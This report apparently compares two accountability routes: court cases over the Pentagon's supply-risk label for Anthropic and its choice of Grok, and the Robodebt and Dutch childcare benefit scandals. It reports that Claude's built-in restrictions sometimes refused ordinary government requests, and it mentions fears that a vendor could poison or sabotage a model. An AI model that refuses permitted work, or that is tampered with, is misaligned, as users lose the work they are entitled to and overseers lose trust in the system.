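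| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the reason was a refused contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

### How Judge Lin tested the Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's case in California rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version first. The government offered no contrary evidence, and its lawyers shifted to arguing that Anthropic might poison a future version.

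The timing also weakened the government's case. Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On March 4, the day after the designation became formal, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close". Lin concluded that the security rationale was probably a pretext.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps. A regulation required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had supplied it instead. The statute required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but he had written only that none were reasonably available.

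These findings would encourage an objector in a similar position, because Lin compared the stated reasons with the evidence and the dates. But she could do so because a statute and a published regulation set out what Hegseth had to do. No statute or regulation backs the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, so a judge would be much less likely to enforce them against the department.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the appeals case, criticized the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He agreed that officials cannot end judicial review just by citing national security, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

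The Pentagon had some evidence of this problem. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had told officials they would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that is accurate, it is a strong reason not to rely on Claude in combat, since a commander under attack can't wait for a vendor's approval, but a weaker reason to call the vendor a potential saboteur.

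### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Anthropic's built-in restrictions had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over an operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

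Lin described similar incidents differently. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into refusals, but it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

The two courts disagreed about the law less than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the statute she applied. The 2018 law let the majority ask "what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also answered the point about deployed models by noting that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI "trapped in amber".

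The majority was also more willing to trust the Pentagon. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the majority's view that national security assessments call for "more deference". CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the government can now use a law against espionage to pressure suppliers over contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson made a similar point in her dissent, reading the 2018 law as covering intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

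Henderson seems right that the majority's definition is too broad, since almost any supplier that enforces a limit on its product could now count as a risk. But the majority has a fair point that a hidden refusal during an operation could be dangerous even if the company meant well.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse expected it to agree, noting that it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in effect unless a court rules otherwise.

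### Speed, remedies and the choice of Grok

Anthropic filed both suits on March 9, and Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures less than three weeks later. If a judge stopped the benefits chatbot that quickly, the chatbot would give fewer than 2,000 wrong answers between the filing and the order, compared with 9,750 during an OSC referral. The D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on April 8. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

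A final victory in court may not end a deployment either. Lin set the designation aside because its errors were substantive, but she noted that the D.C. Circuit had left other security designations in force while officials corrected procedural mistakes. An agency that skipped an impact assessment might therefore keep its system running while it wrote one. Similarly, a judge found that Trump had broken the law in dismissing the inspectors general but refused to reinstate them.

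Judicial deference to the Pentagon would probably hurt anyone challenging the approval of Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas worried that the model was still unpredictable. Both remarks apply to Grok too, but judges who let the Pentagon reject one unpredictable model as too risky would probably also let it accept the risk of another.

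Even Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Anthropic could sue because the government had cut it off from customers and publicly labeled it a threat. An NSA employee with solid evidence that Grok is easy to poison would not have lost a contract, so she probably could not have brought either case.

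## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

People harmed by Australia's Robodebt scheme could go to court, because the government had sent each of them a demand for money. Lawsuits ended the scheme in November 2019, five years after government staff first warned that its method did not comply with the law. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly took childcare benefits from thousands of parents and did not act on an internal legal memo that recommended compensating some of them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

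Neither case was mainly a failure of advanced AI. Robodebt used simple income averaging, which spread a person's pay evenly over a period and treated the result as their actual earnings. The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past data, but only to choose which applications its staff would check.

### How averaging created false debts

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every two weeks, based on what the person earned in that fortnight. Tax records may show only what an employer paid over a whole year. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared tax records with the income people had reported. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain the difference, the system averaged the pay shown in the tax records across fortnights.

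Suppose a woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She earns $20,800 over the year, which averages $800 a fortnight. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and it falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in that fortnight. These rules are invented and simpler than the real ones. All sums in this case are in Australian dollars.

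| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $800 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $6,500 | $2,600 |
| Debt | None | $3,900 |

She reported her income correctly and owes nothing, but the system bills her $3,900. A 10 percent penalty could raise the bill to $4,290.

Averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. According to ANU Reporter, Professor Peter Whiteford found that almost nobody receiving both benefits and income had completely stable earnings.

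The government had a legitimate aim, since some people had received too much. Before Robodebt, staff checked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. They did not have the capacity to check the 866,857 mismatches that Human Services had found for three earlier tax years. Robodebt instead made recipients prove what they had earned up to five years before, according to the public inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department had told people on its website to keep payslips for only six months.

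### The warnings of 2014

Human Services took the idea in October 2014 to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. One Social Services official later told Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission that he or she had thought it was laughable, and another said he had found it so bad that he wanted to swear. Neither said so to Human Services at the time, according to the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

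On November 7, a policy adviser at Social Services wrote that averaging did not accord with the law and that he could not see how anyone would defend the debts in court. On December 18, one of the department's lawyers advised more cautiously that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Human Services had meanwhile calculated that averaging made debts 13 percent larger.

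In February 2015, officials told Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, in a briefing that the plan would need a change in the law. He agreed that officials should work on one. But the proposal that went to a cabinet committee the next month said no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The committee approved it on March 25.

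The 2014 advice is therefore only partly a case of an overruled objection. Morrison had read that the law would have to change, but the proposal hid the problem from the rest of the committee. Social Services also dropped its objection, apparently because a senior Human Services official had given an assurance that the scheme would not use averaging. Nobody wrote the assurance down, and Social Services did not ask its lawyers to look at the plan again.

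In Human Services' 2015 trials, only about 40 percent of people made contact. The department did not properly evaluate the trials before September 2016, when it launched the full online system, which sent 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through that system.

By then the press had published many stories about false debts, including one about a young man's suicide. Human Services paused the online system to fix some of its problems, but ministers publicly attacked the critics and insisted that the method had not changed.

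### How officials misled the Ombudsman

An *ombudsman* investigates complaints about government from outside the departments concerned and recommends remedies, but usually cannot order them. In January 2017, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt, including whether the scheme followed the law.

Social Services asked for new legal advice the same month. Anne Pulford, the lawyer who wrote it, recalled a colleague telling her that the department needed a legal justification for using averaging as a last resort. Her short reply on January 24 said that averaging was lawful as a last resort, but cited no statute or court ruling.

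On February 19, the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice on averaging. Pulford found the 2014 advice and told colleagues that the request covered it. The department sent only the 2017 advice. The investigators had seen the briefing to Morrison, which referred to a change in the law, so they asked again.

On March 1, Social Services sent both pieces of advice. It said the law no longer needed changing because Human Services had revised the scheme to let people correct the tax data. But Human Services had planned to let people do that from the beginning.

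The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services who had approved both replies, intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Human Services was also trying to shape the result. One of its officials told colleagues they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report".

The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, criticized how the system worked but called the debts accurate, given the information available to Human Services. It did not address whether averaging was lawful. The online system restarted, and ministers cited the report as proof that the system was legal.

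The officials' deception explains only part of this failure, because the investigators had the 2014 advice more than a month before they published. They had also drafted a passage on legality but left it out. The Canberra Times quotes the later public inquiry as finding that the investigation "did more harm than good", because it gave the scheme's supporters a way to deflect criticism.

The Ombudsman's office also made its work harder by asking for documents informally. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 1* notes that officials faced no penalty for ignoring such a request, but refusing a formal demand without a reasonable excuse would have been an offense. A benefits agency could answer an inspector general's questions about its chatbot just as selectively. The testers can reduce that risk by listing the documents an investigator should ask for, with their dates.

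### Rulings that changed one case at a time

People could challenge their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On March 8, 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaging was not enough to prove a debt. A lawyer at the Department of Human Services found no legal error in the ruling and advised against an appeal. The department wrote in its case notes that the tribunal's higher level "would not decide differently".

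Human Services nevertheless continued averaging. When it lost a case, it followed the tribunal's order for that person and otherwise ignored the ruling. By mid-April, staff were compiling a list of ten rulings against debts from the online system. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had no easy way to learn that people with similar debts were winning.

If the department had appealed, it might have lost at a higher level, where the ruling would have been harder to ignore. Not appealing allowed the scheme to continue while the department appeared to comply with the tribunal.

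Social Services eventually asked an outside law firm about averaging. The firm's draft advice, delivered in August 2018, was that the law did not permit it. The department never asked the firm to finish the advice and did not act on the draft.

### The lawsuits of 2019

Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, took the issue to the Federal Court in February 2019 on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. Government lawyers advised in March that Human Services had no legal basis for the way it had calculated her debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule.

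A second recipient, Deanna Amato, sued a few months later. In September, the solicitor-general, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. On November 19, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. It then settled Amato's case, and the court declared that her averaged income could not establish a debt.

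The lawsuits achieved in about nine months what the 2014 advice, the Ombudsman and the tribunal had not achieved in more than four years. Human Services could cancel one plaintiff's debt, but Victoria Legal Aid could find another plaintiff, and a public ruling for any of them would have affected the rest. The litigation also led the government to ask its most senior lawyers a question that officials had avoided since 2015.

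In May 2020, the Australian government promised to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and write off debts worth $1.751 billion. That November, it settled a class action for a further $112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after claimants used evidence from the public inquiry to challenge that settlement, the government agreed to pay another $475 million, subject to court approval.

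### The Royal Commission and the officials

A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. A newly elected government set one up in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. She heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government. In her report of July 7, 2023, she called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

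Several of the 57 recommendations published by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) would close gaps that had kept the scheme alive:

- Any legal advice on whether a proposal requires a change in the law should accompany the proposal to cabinet.
- Within three months of receiving draft legal advice, a department should have it finished or record why not.
- The tribunal's successor should publish first-level rulings that raise important legal questions.
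- Officials should have a legal duty to do their best to help the Ombudsman.

Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says the reforms to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. These changes are useful, but the inquiry could not stop Robodebt because it began almost three years after the scheme ended.

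Holmes also referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. The commission at first declined to investigate, but had to reconsider after its watchdog found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

In March 2026, the commission found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell of Human Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, who had run Human Services. Morrison welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026). Holmes had found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled, which he had always denied.

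The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because what they had admitted to its investigators could not be used against them in a criminal trial. An inquiry that can make officials answer questions will often face this trade-off, since it may learn more about what happened but make it harder to punish anyone.

### The Dutch system

The Dutch affair had three parts, and the risk model was only one of them.

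The Dutch tax authority pays working parents a childcare benefit in advance, and they pay part of the cost themselves. If a parent could not prove she had paid her full share, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who was €200 short could owe €10,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years.

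From 2013, a fraud team looked for childcare agencies that might be helping parents cheat, and it treated each agency's parents as a group. In 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven, mostly without evidence that the individual parents had done anything wrong.

The authority also introduced a risk model trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application a risk score, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked an application did not know why the model had scored it as risky.

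The Dutch risk model made some parents more likely to be checked under a rule that severely punished small mistakes, but it did not calculate debts or cancel benefits. A perfectly fair model would have changed which parents were checked, but many parents would still have lost their entire benefit over a missing receipt.

### The Palmen memo and the Dutch Ombudsman

Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser in the tax authority's benefits department, reviewed the Eindhoven case and concluded in a March 2017 memo that the authority had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her managers did not follow the advice, and the memo did not become public until October 2020.

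Palmen's memo was about the fraud team's treatment of one group of families, not about an algorithm. It still resembles an overruled objection, because she put a specific legal problem and a remedy in writing for managers who could have acted. Later investigators had trouble establishing how far up the hierarchy the memo had gone.

The Dutch National Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published a report on the same case in August 2017, within five months of Palmen's memo. He found that the tax authority had treated 232 families unfairly and recommended compensation. He correctly answered the central question, which the Australian Ombudsman had avoided that spring. The families still waited more than two years for compensation because the tax authority did not have to follow his recommendations.

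### How the Dutch affair came out

From September 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated what had happened to the parents. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for facts and documents. Leijten was in the opposition, but Omtzigt's party was part of the government, so ministers could not easily dismiss the questions as partisan. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented many of the parents, had been fighting the authority in court for years.

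In June 2019, Menno Snel, the junior minister responsible for the tax authority, admitted that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents. He asked a committee of outside experts to investigate, and that November it reported "institutional bias" against them. Snel resigned in December. In October, the Council of State had abandoned the all-or-nothing rule, letting the authority reclaim only the part of the benefit that a parent could not justify. The Council later acknowledged that it had taken too long to do so.

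A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials, including Palmen, in public in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out on December 17. It blamed the tax authority and ministers, but also parliament for passing such a strict law and judges for upholding the harsh reading of it. The government resigned on January 15, 2021.

The resignation was a dramatic act of accountability, but it did little to remedy the harm. An election was only two months away, and Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then became prime minister again. Parents gained more from the government's promise, made the month before it resigned, to pay each victim at least €30,000. By 2025, nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the government had recognized more than 40,000 as victims. Many were still waiting for a decision on their additional losses. The expected cost had risen from about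 €500 million to well over €5 billion.

Palmen became the junior minister in charge of the compensation program in December 2024. No one appears to have gone to prison over either scandal.

### The two timelines

The months in this table run from November 2014 for Robodebt and from March 2017, the date of Palmen's memo, for the Dutch affair.

| Body | Robodebt | Dutch affair |
|---|---|---|
| Government legal and policy staff | Months 0–1: warned that averaging did not fit the law | Month 0: advised compensating the Eindhoven parents |
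| Senior officials | Month 4: sent cabinet a proposal that left out averaging | Did not follow the advice |
| Ombudsman | Month 29: did not address legality | Month 5: found unfair treatment and recommended compensation |
| Tribunal or highest court | From month 28: ruled against individual debts | Until month 31: upheld the all-or-nothing rule |
| Halt | Month 60, after two lawsuits | Month 31 for the rule; the risk model went out of use in 2020 |
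| Public inquiry | Month 104: reported | Month 45: reported |

The warnings came at different stages, so the speeds of the two halts are not directly comparable, although the Dutch one looks twice as fast. Australian officials warned about Robodebt before it began, but when Palmen wrote her memo, the Eindhoven families had already been without their benefits for almost three years. Parents had been losing money under the all-or-nothing rule for even longer.

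In Australia, tribunal members saw the problem with Robodebt early, and a court case later ended the scheme. In the Netherlands, the highest court contributed to the problem until 2019, and reporters and members of parliament did more to expose it. Press coverage alone did not stop Robodebt, which continued for nearly three years after newspapers began covering it widely. Dutch reporters had the help of politicians, who could turn each story into a question that a minister had to answer.

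In both countries, officials had a correct legal warning in their files and carried on. But these two scandals can't show how often this happens, because when a department drops an unlawful scheme after its lawyers object, no royal commission reports it to the public.

### Systems with no obvious victims

Each Robodebt victim received a letter that stated a sum of money. The letters let victims know they had been affected, gave them a decision to challenge, and later helped the government calculate refunds. Even with these advantages, stopping the scheme took years.

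The benefits chatbot would leave much weaker evidence. If it wrongly told a woman that she didn't qualify, she would receive no letter and might never learn of the mistake. Unless the agency kept the conversations, it could not find her later to pay her. The testers should ask the agency to save the chatbot's answers and a way to contact the people who received them, with suitable privacy protections. The program head might agree to this more readily than to delaying the launch.

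Grok's use on classified networks is harder still to review, because secrecy could keep victims from proving that anyone had used it. Court challenges like Australia's would be nearly useless, and reporters would struggle to find victims who could explain what had gone wrong. The Dutch approach of investigating through the legislature might partly work, because members of a congressional committee with access to classified information could question officials and demand documents without first finding a victim.

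The two legal warnings were also easier to settle than most safety objections. A court could decide whether Australian law allowed averaging, and the answer applied to everyone with a debt of that kind. Testers who say that Grok is easier to manipulate than its rivals describe a difference of degree, which a new version might reduce or make worse. Their evidence will go out of date much faster than the 2014 advice did, so a review that took five years would probably examine a model the military no longer used.
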